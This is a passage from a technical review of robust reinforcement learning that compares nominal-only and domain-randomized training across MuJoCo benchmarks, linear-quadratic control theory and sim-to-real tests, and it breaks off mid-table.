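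The DR baseline used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from fresh data and discards it after each round of updates. The other baselines included plain PPO, a version called CPPO that constrains the CVaR, and PolyGRAD, the diffusion method that AD-RRL extends. Like AD-RRL, PolyGRAD trains on generated trajectories, but it doesn't steer them toward low returns.

AD-RRL did better than DR and M2TD3 under most of the shifts, though the differences on Reacher were small. AD-RRL's returns fell under some extreme changes, such as a much heavier cart in InvertedPendulum. Foffano and colleagues suspect that the model rarely generates trajectories relevant to such changes, because it stays close to what is plausible under the nominal dynamics.

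The comparison with PolyGRAD is the most informative part of the experiment because the two methods share their data and most of their code. PolyGRAD did slightly better on the nominal Hopper, but its performance dropped more when the physics changed. So steering toward bad trajectories seems to improve robustness even when all the real data is nominal. The experiment doesn't show whether nominal data is as good as full-set data, since no version of either method was trained on varied physics.

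The methods already differed in the nominal environment. The table gives mean returns there.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | −4.0 | 1,000 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.5 | 1,000 |
| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 | −6.1 | 980 |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.2 | 1,000 |
| DR on PPO | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | −15.8 | 1,000 |
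| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | −21.3 | 635 |

Before the physics changes, AD-RRL's return is between about 960 and 1,970 higher than DR's on the three walking robots. It could therefore lose more return than DR after the change and still finish higher. A higher return is better whatever its source, but this initial lead is weak evidence of robustness.

### Did the full-set baselines train across the set?

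The comparison does seem to be between nominal and full-set data, although the main text of the paper says that all agents trained with fixed physics, which would mean that neither DR nor M2TD3 was a full-set method in this experiment. According to the appendix, however, DR drew new parameters uniformly from a set of ranges, such as 0.5 to 6.5 for Hopper's mass and 0.1 to 3.0 for its floor friction. For M2TD3, Foffano and colleagues used the original code and wrote a new configuration for Reacher, with motor strengths from 50 to 500.

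However, DR's ranges did not include gravity, so the gravity tests measure its performance outside its uncertainty set. They aren't evidence about its performance within that set.

The next table shows a bigger problem with M2TD3. It compares M2TD3's returns in the nominal environment here with the worst-case returns Tanabe and colleagues reported for it with one uncertain parameter.

| Task | Nominal return, AD-RRL paper | Worst-case return, original paper |
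|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 362 | 621 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,117 | 3,140 |
| Walker | 2,948 | 2,830 |
| InvertedPendulum | 635 | 822 |

A policy should normally do much better in the nominal environment than in its worst one. Here M2TD3's nominal returns are about the same as its earlier worst-case returns, or lower. This may be partly because it trained for only 1.5 million steps, fewer than in the original experiments. But on Hopper the standard error is only 14, so every run probably ended up with a similarly poor policy. AD-RRL leads there because M2TD3 failed to learn the task, which has little to do with robustness.

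The base algorithms also differ, and PPO is a weak choice on HalfCheetah. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, trained ordinary agents for 1 million steps in the nominal HalfCheetah and tested them with physical parameters changed by up to 10%. PPO scored about 1,470 and SAC about 8,130. AD-RRL's 4,126 in the nominal environment is about half of SAC's score, although the two papers may have used different versions of the task. A version of DR built on SAC might well have beaten AD-RRL on this robot.

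Testing one parameter at a time also favors AD-RRL. DR trained on combinations of mass and friction, and learning to handle them probably lowered its return in milder environments. The tests never combined a heavy torso with a slick floor, so the results omit any benefit DR gained in such conditions. They also measured average returns at each parameter value rather than the lowest return over a joint set.

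### Twice the data for the baselines

In a second experiment, Foffano and colleagues gave the baselines that don't learn a model of the environment 3 million steps and left AD-RRL at 1.5 million. They considered this reasonable because those baselines run much faster. AD-RRL took 3 days and 20 hours per task on a computing cluster, while M2TD3 took between 2 and 3.5 hours on a laptop and DR took about half an hour.

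With the extra data, M2TD3 overtook AD-RRL on Walker when the physics changed, although the two had about the same nominal return. This would be expected if full-set training improves robustness and M2TD3 had needed more steps. On Hopper, M2TD3 still did not improve, and on one of the easier tasks its return fell late in training. On average, AD-RRL still matched or beat the baselines.

DR got worse with more data on Walker and Hopper. Foffano and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting to the nominal environment, but that is an odd explanation for DR because it trained on a range of masses and frictions. Chance is at least as plausible, since each result averages five runs and DR's standard errors in the first experiment were around 500 on the walking robots.

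### EWoK against domain randomization

The fairest win for a nominal-only method is on Cartpole. Wang and colleagues compared EWoK with DR using the same base algorithms, PPO (20 training runs) and Double DQN (40 runs), a method for tasks with a few discrete actions. They trained a separate DR agent for each parameter they varied, but only one EWoK agent for all of them. EWoK still did better than both DR and the ordinary algorithm when the cart's mass, the pole's mass or length, or gravity moved away from its nominal value. The tests included pole lengths of up to 5.0, ten times the nominal value.

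Unlike DR, EWoK chooses next states pessimistically, so the result could be due to pessimism rather than nominal data. Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent that applies EWoK's resampling in randomized environments, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

EWoK also got more data from the simulator because it drew 15 possible next states to choose from at every step, or 750,000 over 50,000 training steps. DR had to spread its steps across many environments.

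Cartpole is also unusually friendly to nominal data, because changing the physics can't take the agent far from familiar states.

Wang and colleagues tested EWoK on standing, walking and running tasks with a walking robot from another MuJoCo suite, but they discuss those results only in comparison with ordinary SAC and TD3. EWoK generally lost less return than these algorithms when the robot's joint damping, thigh length or torso length changed, but its nominal return was somewhat lower in the running task. Stronger resampling made the robot more robust to noise in its actions, though Wang and colleagues warn that too much can make a policy overcautious. These results support using pessimism with nominal data over using no pessimism, but they don't show how DR would have performed.

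### DR-SAC and the missing full-set baseline

DR-SAC learns from a fixed set of nominal transitions and uses a generative model to sample next states. Cui and colleagues tested it on Pendulum, Cartpole, LunarLander, Reacher and HalfCheetah. In LunarLander, they reduced the spacecraft's engine power. With 20% perturbations, DR-SAC averaged 240, while every other method scored below 180. With 30% less power, it scored 9.8 times as high as SAC.

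The gain is less general than that ratio suggests. LunarLander returns can fall close to zero, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. On Pendulum, DR-SAC did 35% better than SAC when the rod's length changed by 20%. On HalfCheetah, when Cui and colleagues changed the damping of the back joints by up to 50%, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 while SAC fell below 5,950, a difference of only about 6%.

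In Cartpole, Cui and colleagues made sure that every agent reached the maximum return of 500 in the nominal environment before they tested it. DR-SAC therefore had no advantage in nominal return, unlike AD-RRL, but it still beat RFQI, the other robust method, when random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own.

None of the baselines trained on data from perturbed environments. It would have been simple to add one by collecting a second dataset of a million transitions, with the physics varied between episodes, and training ordinary SAC on it. As it stands, the experiments show that DR-SAC is more robust than several algorithms trained on the same nominal data.

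### Self-paced training and a misleading baseline name

Satheesh and colleagues address a different weakness of nominal-only methods. A small relative-entropy ball yields a policy that isn't very robust, but starting with a large one may make the agent overcautious or prevent it from learning. Their method, DR-SPCRL, begins with a small radius $\epsilon$ and increases it during training.

The dual form of the worst case includes the term $-\beta\epsilon$, so a slightly larger radius lowers the worst-case value of a single step at a rate of $\beta$. Adding this up over future steps gives

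$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\epsilon}=-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\beta],$$

where $V$ is the policy's robust value. DR-SPCRL uses this cost to set the pace:

$$\epsilon\leftarrow\epsilon-\lambda\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}[\beta]+2a(\epsilon-\epsilon_{\max})\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size, $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the target radius, and $a$ is the strength of the pull toward that target. The radius grows when extra robustness reduces performance only a little, and shrinks when it reduces performance a lot. Unless $\beta$ falls to zero, the radius settles somewhat below the target.

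The published algorithm seems to have the one-sample problem, so a fully trained $\beta$ would be zero and the update would reduce to the ordinary one. Until $\beta$ reaches zero, the method subtracts a penalty of $\beta\epsilon$ from the next state's value in every target. This penalty may explain more of the method's effect than the ball does.

Satheesh and colleagues trained agents on four MuJoCo robots for 1 million steps, with five runs per method, and report an average improvement of 24.1% under perturbations. One of their baselines is called "Domain Randomization", but it draws a random radius during training and leaves the physics at its default. The paper has no full-set baseline, so its results are not evidence that nominal-only training beats domain randomization in the usual sense.

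The table gives average returns when each physical parameter could be up to 50% above or below its nominal value.

| Task and base algorithm | Ordinary | Fixed radius | Random radius | Self-paced radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 386 | 478 | 448 | 935 |
| Hopper, PPO | 416 | 267 | 313 | 474 |
| Walker, PPO | 611 | 293 | 368 | 636 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 2,224 | 2,136 | 1,990 | 2,711 |
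| Hopper, DDPG | 353 | 415 | 629 | 555 |
| Walker, DDPG | 269 | 290 | 402 | 469 |

The fixed radius does worse than no robustness on three of the six rows, so the schedule matters. A poorly tuned nominal-only method could therefore make nominal-only training in general look worse than it is. The self-paced method has the best mean on every row except Hopper with DDPG, but these means are averages over random physics, not worst-case returns.

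### Robust Gymnasium

A shared benchmark could settle some of these questions. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides one with over 60 tasks, covering walking robots, robot arms and hands, tasks with safety limits, and tasks with several agents. Users can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and one adversary is a large language model that picks false observations.

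The benchmark has two settings that resemble the choice between nominal and full-set training. With "in-training" disruption, the agent faces the disturbance in both training and testing. With "post-training" disruption, it encounters the disturbance only in testing. Gu and colleagues compared these settings for PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah, with random noise in the observations or the actions. As the noise increased, performance fell faster for agents that had trained without it.

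This result is consistent with the case for varied training data, but the test is narrow. It adds noise at each step but doesn't change the robot's mass or the floor's friction. The agent trained with noise is also tested at the same noise level, which is easier than preparing for a range. PPO and SAC have no built-in pessimism about the environment, so the experiment doesn't test whether a robust learning rule could make up for missing data.

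Gu and colleagues also tested four robust algorithms under changes to the environment, such as different gravity and body shapes, but only with the changes applied during training. They mostly measured performance in the deployment environment rather than the lowest return over a set of environments. Their benchmark could be used to compare nominal and full-set data for robust methods, but the published experiments don't include that comparison.

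### What a fair comparison requires

The simplest way to improve on the AD-RRL experiment would be to run AD-RRL and PolyGRAD again with new physics in every episode. This would give four agents with the same base algorithm:

| Agent | Real data | Generated trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGRAD | nominal | ordinary |
| AD-RRL | nominal | steered toward low returns |
| PolyGRAD with DR | full-set | ordinary |
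| AD-RRL with DR | full-set | steered toward low returns |

If AD-RRL matched its DR version in the worst case, that would be evidence that nominal data can be enough. The same comparison would work for EWoK or DR-SAC. It should also include M2TD3, but only after the researchers have checked that their implementation reaches its published scores.

Every method should get the same budget of simulator steps, including the extra next states that EWoK draws and any episodes used to search for bad environments. Reporting computing time and results at several budgets would also help, since some methods learn slowly but run fast. With only one budget, the choice between 1.5 million and 3 million steps can determine which method scores higher, as it did for M2TD3 and AD-RRL on Walker.

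To compare the methods fairly, researchers should tune a nominal-only method's settings, such as $\alpha$ or the radius, either on nominal data or on the same number of perturbed test episodes as they use to tune the full-set methods.

The test should vary all the uncertain parameters together and report the lowest return. Because the lowest of many noisy averages tends to underestimate the true minimum, the researchers could find the worst environment and then estimate its return with new episodes. They should also report nominal returns, so readers can tell a robust policy from one that is simply better at walking.

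Five training runs are too few to detect small differences between methods. M2TD3's standard error of 599 on the nominal Walker implies a standard deviation of about 1,340 between runs. If both methods varied that much, it would take nearly 60 runs of each for a difference of 500 to reach two standard errors. Less variable algorithms would need fewer runs, but small differences would still take many to detect.

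A second test should use changes outside the uncertainty set, such as altered gravity for agents trained with varied masses and frictions. Full-set methods have an advantage on the parameters varied in training but may have none on others. Nominal-only methods have their best chance of doing better on this test because they don't need a list of parameters. Its results should be kept separate from worst-case results within the set, because a method could easily do better on one test and worse on the other.

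## What does training across the set cost?

Full-set training, unlike nominal-only training, requires a simulator whose physics the designers can change, and it requires them to decide in advance what to change and by how much. Some full-set methods, mainly those that optimize for the worst case rather than the average, also achieve lower return in ordinary conditions.

### Access to a simulator and a set

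For M2TD3, Tanabe and colleagues assume a simulator with adjustable uncertain parameters, in which the agent can train at any value in the uncertainty set and switch values between episodes. They also assume that the real environment corresponds to some value in the set. Domain randomization (DR) requires the same access to the simulator. This access is easy to provide in MuJoCo, and *RRLS* does so with two functions, one that reads the physical parameters and one that sets them.

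Elsewhere, training across the set can be difficult or impossible. Engineers who train an agent on a physical robot can't triple the mass of the robot's torso between episodes. A company that has only the logs of a working machine can fit a model to them, but the model will have no setting for friction if friction never varied in the logs. Even with a good simulator, the designers may not know which parts will wear or what the floor will be like, so they can't specify the set. Nominal-only methods such as DR-SAC can still train an agent in these cases, although someone has to choose how pessimistic to make them.

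Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on robust Markov decision processes, and Robust MPO, don't have to run episodes at arbitrary parameter values, which helps if building a simulator valid across the whole set would be tedious. These methods usually need other assumptions, such as a finite number of states and actions or a finite uncertainty set. Robust MPO still needs a few perturbed simulators.

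### Average return

Zouitine and colleagues report average returns over the same grids they used to measure worst-case returns. The table uses the same normalization as for worst-case returns, with TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 1.65 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
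| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RARL | 0.69 | −1.30 | −0.99 | 0.47 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | 0.44 | −0.58 | −0.85 | −0.83 | −1.08 | −0.58 |

Training on the full set doesn't lower the average return by itself, since DR and M2TD3 both have higher average returns than nominal-only TD3 on every robot. The loss comes from the objective. M2TD3 gives up about 40% of the improvement that DR achieves, in exchange for a better worst case on most robots. RARL makes a worse tradeoff. It beats TD3 in the worst case on all five robots, but its average return is lower than TD3's on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Zouitine and colleagues cite RARL as an example of how a robust algorithm can produce policies of little practical use.

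These averages give every grid point equal weight. Walker's default friction is near the low end of its range, so most of the Walker average comes from floors with much more grip. Designers who expect conditions close to nominal would care more about the nominal return, but there is little evidence on it. In the nominal tests by Foffano and colleagues, adding DR to PPO had no consistent effect on the walking robots.

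The size of the trade-off also varies a lot between tasks. These are average returns from Tanabe and colleagues, with M2TD3's lead over DR on each measure.

| Task | DR, average | M2TD3, average | M2TD3's lead, average | M2TD3's lead, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 6,320 | 5,440 | −880 | +2,490 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 5,930 | 3,890 | −2,040 | −50 |
| Hopper 2 | 1,890 | 2,510 | +620 | +65 |

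On Ant 2, M2TD3 has a large gain in worst-case return (2490) and a modest loss in average return (880). Suppose a robot meets its policy's worst environment with probability $p$ and otherwise a random one from the grid. M2TD3 then has the higher expected return if $2490p>880(1-p)$, or $p$ above about 26%. On HalfCheetah 1, M2TD3 loses a third of the average return and gains nothing in the worst case, so no value of $p$ would justify using it.

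On Hopper 2, DR has a lower average than M2TD3 by almost six standard errors, even though DR is trained to maximize the average. DR's training evidently failed to find the best policy for its objective. Across the 17 main tasks, DR has the higher average on 11 and M2TD3 on six.

Worst-case training can also take longer. In the Walker training curves from Zouitine and colleagues, TD3 and DR improve steeply at the start, while M2TD3 and RARL lag behind. M2TD3 is highest after 5 million steps, and RARL levels off only near the end. With far fewer training steps, DR might therefore be the better choice even if only worst-case performance matters.

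### Wide and narrow sets

Tanabe and colleagues also made versions of HalfCheetah 1 and Hopper 1 with smaller uncertainty sets.

| Task | M2TD3, worst case | DR, worst case | M2TD3, average | DR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | 3,190 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 6,760 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 | 528 | 2,680 | 2,570 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | 3,420 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

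Narrowing the set raises every score, partly because the test then covers a smaller range of conditions. More surprisingly, DR has a better worst-case score than M2TD3 on both small sets, even though M2TD3 optimizes for the worst case. DR leads by nearly seven standard errors on Small HalfCheetah 1, but by only 1.6 on Small Hopper 1.

A perfect max-min learner could never do worse in this comparison, so M2TD3 must have learned a suboptimal policy. Tanabe and colleagues call this a limitation of their method and again attribute it to the harder max-min optimization. They expect it to matter most when returns hardly vary across the set, because a policy with a high average return then usually has a high worst-case return too.

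Small Hopper 1 fits that account well, since DR's worst case there is within 1% of its average. On Small HalfCheetah 1 the gap is 17%, so returns do vary, and M2TD3's optimization problems probably matter more. On both tasks, DR's return in its worst environment is higher than M2TD3's average return, so M2TD3 has learned a worse policy rather than traded average return for safety.

A small set is not always better, however. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* that a large set can make the policy so cautious that it underperforms in every environment, but a small set may not contain the environment in which the robot ends up working.

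### Widening the range during training

One way around the dilemma is to start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves. DORAEMON, a method by Tiboni and colleagues whose name comes from "domain randomization via entropy maximization", does this with the distribution from which DR draws its parameters. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. DORAEMON looks for the distribution $\nu$ that solves

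$$\max_{\nu}\ \text{entropy}(\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\omega\sim\nu}(\text{the policy succeeds})\ge\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a success rate that the user sets. It also limits how far $\nu$ can move in one update. Training therefore begins with easy variation, and harder variation comes in once the policy can handle it. DR-SPCRL does something similar for nominal-only training when it gradually increases the radius of its ball.

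The constraint applies to the average success rate, so it doesn't protect the worst case. With $\alpha=0.8$, the policy may fail in a fifth of the draws, and those could include every draw with a slippery floor. The method also needs a definition of success, which is natural for pushing an object to a target but less so for walking as fast as possible.

### Fitting the range to real data

If logs from the real system exist, the designers can use them to choose the range. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study the version in which a Gaussian distribution over the parameters replaces the uniform one. Its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are the values that make the recorded transitions most probable:

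$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\omega(s'_i\,|\,s_i,a_i)\big].$$

The agent then trains with DR, drawing parameters from the fitted distribution. Part of the motivation is a bound for uniform DR by Chen and colleagues (2022). Its tightened form limits the shortfall from the best policy for the real system to order $M^3\log(MH)$, where $M$ is the number of clearly distinguishable candidate simulators and $H$ is the length of an episode. The bound grows quickly with $M$, and uniform DR doesn't use data that could rule candidates out. Fickinger and colleagues say that DROPO, an earlier method of this kind, transferred better than uniform DR in experiments.

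The main theorem is that as the logs grow, the fitted distribution converges to the real system's parameters $\omega^*$, with $\mu$ tending to $\omega^*$ and $\Sigma$ to zero. Under the basic assumptions, the probability of an error larger than any fixed size tends to zero. If the log-likelihood also changes smoothly enough with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the estimate converges with probability one.

Since $\Sigma$ tends to zero as the data grows, the fitted range shrinks to a point, and this version of DR becomes ordinary training in a single, correct environment. That is ideal for one machine whose physics stay the same, but it doesn't help with a fleet of robots that differ from one another, because the theorem assumes a single true $\omega^*$.

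The other assumptions are fairly strong. The real system must belong to the simulator family. For given $s$ and $a$, the next state must have a bounded probability density that varies continuously with $\omega$. A deterministic simulator with continuous states has no such density, so a MuJoCo task would need added noise. The logs must also be informative. If Walker's foot never slips in them, a wide range of friction values could explain the data equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that in that case the estimate converges to the set of distributions that are indistinguishable given the data, but they can't bound the size of that set. The theorems also don't give the number of transitions needed for a given accuracy.

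### Theory from linear-quadratic control

A simpler problem gives more precise results on the cost of a wide range. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the aim is to minimize a quadratic cost:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad \text{cost}=\text{long-run average of } x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the action, and $w_t$ is random noise. $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties for large states and large actions.

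Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, suppose that the designer doesn't know $A$ and $B$. The designer runs $N$ experiments, estimates the matrices by least squares, and draws a confidence region around the estimate. There are then three ways to design a controller. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as the truth, much like nominal-only training without pessimism. DR minimizes the average cost over the confidence region. Robust control guards against the worst system in the region. (In this paper, "worst" means the largest gap from that system's own optimal cost, which makes the analysis easier, and not the highest cost.)

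The excess cost is the cost above that of the best controller for the true system. These are the leading terms of the upper bounds, without constants.

| Design | Leading term |
|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | $\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ |
| Domain randomization | $\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$ |
| Robust control | $d\,\Vert HF^{-1}\Vert/N$ |

The matrix $F$ measures how much one experiment reveals about each unknown parameter, $H$ measures how much an error in each parameter hurts performance, and $d$ is the number of unknown parameters. Earlier work showed that no method can beat the rate $\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})/N$, so DR is as efficient as possible when $N$ is large.

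The robust bound is worse because robust control is designed for the most harmful direction of error, so its bound treats every parameter as if it were the most harmful one. Suppose there are three unknown parameters and $HF^{-1}$ is diagonal with entries 10, 1 and 1. The trace is the sum of the entries, 12, while the robust bound uses the largest entry times the number of parameters, 30. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that this gap is unavoidable, and their experiments support the conjecture, but they have no matching lower bound, so they haven't ruled out that robust control is just as efficient.

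Nominal design has the optimal rate too, so these results don't favor full-set training when data are plentiful. A more general bound in the same paper shows what the spread costs. For DR with any sufficiently narrow distribution centered on the estimate, the excess cost is at most

$$\frac{8\,\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}+2\,\mathrm{tr}(VH)+\text{other terms},$$

where $V$ is the covariance of the distribution. (The other terms either shrink faster or cover unlikely estimation errors.) The bound is lowest at $V=0$, which is certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues chose a uniform distribution over the confidence region because its covariance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. It is about as wide as it can be without slowing the rate.

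Some spread is worth accepting because, with little data, a controller designed only for the estimated system may fail to stabilize the true one. In one of their examples, the true system multiplies the state by 1.05 at each step, and the estimate is 1.01. Certainty equivalence subtracts 0.0424 times the state, which would stabilize the estimated system. The true one still grows by a factor of 1.0076 per step, so its cost is infinite. If the uncertainty set includes 1.05 and stays between 0.3 and 1.8, robust control has to pick a controller that stabilizes the true system.

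Fujinami and colleagues prove that robust control can start working with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. They couldn't prove the same for domain randomization (DR), for which their theorem requires even more experiments than for certainty equivalence. In simulations of a system with three state variables, however, both DR and robust control stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As the data grew, DR improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. With little data, DR also beat certainty equivalence on a nonlinear pendulum.

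This uncertainty comes from not knowing one fixed system exactly, and it disappears as data accumulate. The MuJoCo uncertainty boxes stay the same width however long the agent trains, so the optimal rate doesn't carry over to them. The small-data results are closer to the MuJoCo comparisons because the uncertainty is still large.

### Fresh draws or a fixed sample

Designers can save some computation by drawing a few environments at the start and training only on those. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) compares this with drawing new environments at every gradient step, using a linearized cart and pole with a pole length between 0.2 and 0.8 meters. Both versions used eight systems per step for 10,000 steps, and the comparison covered 1,000 independent trials.

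Controllers trained on fresh draws had a lower average cost over the full range of pole lengths and varied less from trial to trial. The run time rose by 22%, from 33.1 to 40.5 seconds. A fixed sample of eight has a $0.9^8$, or about 43%, chance of including no pole from the shortest tenth of the range, whereas 80,000 fresh draws will cover the whole range densely. The result supports the standard DR practice of drawing new parameters for every episode.

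Nguyen-Le and Matni also prove that fresh draws lead to a nearly optimal controller, but only if the system matrices differ by less than about 0.00002 across the set. They call this condition very restrictive. In their experiment, they tuned the settings by hand rather than taking them from the theorem.

### Policies that infer the environment

A policy with memory can be less cautious, because it can work out which environment it is in. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with two possible systems,

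$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t,\qquad a=1.1\ \text{or}\ a=-1.1.$$

A linear controller without memory sets $u_t=kx_t$, and the state converges to zero only if $a+k$ lies between −1 and 1. This requires $k$ below −0.1 for $a=1.1$ and above 0.1 for $a=-1.1$, so no single $k$ works. But $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$ stabilizes both systems. Once the motion settles into its pattern, the previous state has the same sign as the current one if $a$ is positive and the opposite sign if $a$ is negative, so the same rule pushes the next state toward zero in both cases.

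No linear controller, however long its memory, can stabilize the system $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t+w_t$ for both $b=1.1$ and $b=-1.1$. A rule that pushes the state toward zero for one value of $b$ pushes it away for the other. A nonlinear policy could apply a small input, observe which way the state moves, and choose its next inputs accordingly.

Longer memory also makes the policy larger and may make it harder to train, so Fujinami and colleagues start with the current state alone and add past states only when training stalls. On ten linearized pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5.0, the control cost began to fall substantially once the controller used five states. Their convergence proof again requires very similar systems, and they must be even more similar as the memory grows, even though memory is most useful when the systems differ.

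Xie and colleagues apply the idea to robots with a method called SIRSA, which infers an uncertainty set rather than a single environment. At each step:

1. Several networks take the current uncertainty set and the recent transitions as input, and each predicts the physical parameters.
2. The mean of the predictions becomes the center of a new set, and their standard deviation becomes its width.
3. The policy receives the state and the new set as inputs, and chooses an action.

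SIRSA trains the policy to be robust only to parameter values that are still uncertain. It samples values from the current set, uses a critic to estimate the return under each, and trains the policy to raise the average of the lowest fraction of these estimates, which is a CVaR objective.

In one test, a robot arm must insert a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes. The nearer box fits only small pegs, and the farther one fits any peg. The arm can learn within a few movements how strongly it responds to commands, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying the peg. A sensible policy therefore adapts to how strongly the arm responds and stays cautious about the peg's size.

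The next table compares five methods on that task and on a version of HalfCheetah with uncertain mass, friction and joint failures. The worst case is the lowest return in 50 sampled environments, averaged over 20 uncertainty sets and ten training runs. EPOpt trains on the worst fraction of environments from the whole training range, and its multi-set version also takes the current, narrower set as input.

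| Method | HalfCheetah, worst case | HalfCheetah, average | Peg, worst case | Peg, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | 2,272 | 2,717 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| Multi-set EPOpt | 3,806 | 4,477 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| Inference with an average objective | 3,774 | 4,393 | 73.7 | 101.3 |
| SIRSA | 4,146 | 4,872 | 83.4 | 109.5 |
| Policy given the true parameters | 4,246 | 4,851 | 78.2 | 122.0 |

Giving the policy its uncertainty set as an input helped a great deal. Multi-set EPOpt, which does this, beat EPOpt by more than four standard errors in the worst case on both tasks, and its average was also higher. Xie and colleagues attribute EPOpt's low scores to overcaution, because it optimizes for the widest possible set. Overcaution can't be the only cause, since WCPG, another risk-averse method trained on the same wide range, scored 3,747 in the worst case on HalfCheetah. EPOpt probably also had trouble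 learning the task.

SIRSA came close to the policy given the true parameters, except in average return on the peg task. Its advantage over inference with an average objective is less certain, at 1.1 standard errors on HalfCheetah and 1.6 on the peg task. Most of the benefit may therefore come from knowing more about the environment rather than from caution about the remaining uncertainty. On a four-legged robot, all the methods, including the policy with the true parameters, did about equally well, so there was little to gain from inference.

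Inference also made SIRSA less dependent on the initial set. When Xie and colleagues gave the agents sets that didn't contain the true environment, SIRSA's performance fell more slowly than multi-set EPOpt's, since SIRSA could move its estimate outside the initial set. Specifying the right set in advance therefore matters less, but SIRSA still needs a varied simulator, because its networks learn to infer the parameters from training environments whose true values are known. SIRSA also doesn't choose actions to learn about its environment. If identifying a parameter takes a deliberate sequence of movements, the agent would have to weigh the information gained against the risk of falling.

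## Does the result hold outside simulated locomotion?

Results from other settings are more mixed than those from MuJoCo. Domain randomization (DR) produced a policy that worked on a real robot arm, but a vibration controller trained with DR did worse on hardware than a classical controller designed for the nominal system. In a laser simulation, widening the training range made little difference. A language model trained on perturbed tasks was clearly more robust than one trained on clean tasks, and some of the gain extended to kinds of perturbation it hadn't been trained on.

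### A real robot arm

Peng and colleagues trained a seven-jointed arm to push a puck to a random spot on a table. They randomized 95 parameters of a MuJoCo model, including each link's mass, each joint's damping, the puck's mass and friction, the table's height, the time between actions and the sensor noise. The timing and noise varied at every step, while parameters such as mass stayed fixed within each episode.

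The policy then ran on the real arm without further training. Unlike the DR policies in the MuJoCo comparisons, it had memory, which Peng and colleagues argue helps a policy cope with more variation. Part of its success may therefore come from the memory rather than the randomized data.

Testing on one real arm also covers only one environment. The experiment shows that the policy worked on that arm, but it can't measure the worst case across variations such as worn joints or heavier pucks.

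### Why a grid inside the set is not enough

Let $P^*$ be the transition kernel of the real environment. The worst-case return over the uncertainty set is a lower bound on the real return,

$$R(\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P),$$

only if $P^*$ belongs to $\mathcal P$. The MuJoCo benchmarks meet this condition by design, since their test grids come from the same box as the training parameters. A real environment may not.

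A real environment can fall outside the uncertainty set because a parameter is out of range, such as a floor with friction 0.05 when the training range stopped at 0.1. Widening the range would fix that. But the simulator may also leave out an effect. If it has no setting for a loose joint, no combination of masses and frictions will reproduce one exactly. A policy trained on varied physics might still work if the missing effect resembles something it trained on, but only a test outside the set, such as the gravity tests in the AD-RRL experiments, can show whether it does.

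### Vibration in a car's powertrain

A sudden change in a car's driving force makes its shafts twist and its body vibrate. Backlash, the small gap between gear teeth, makes this worse because the parts separate and then collide. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) tested controllers for this problem in simulation and on a test bench.

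The nominal controller is an $H_2$ controller, a classical design computed from a linear model without backlash. The DR controller is a TD3 policy. Its training varied two masses, three damping coefficients and the gap width by up to 50% either way, and also randomized the target positions for the vehicle body. A combined controller adds the output of a DR-trained TD3 policy to that of the $H_2$ controller. The table gives the tracking error, so lower is better. Results for the two learned controllers are averaged over five training runs.

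| Test | No control | Nominal $H_2$ | DR | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, linear nominal model | 2.69 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
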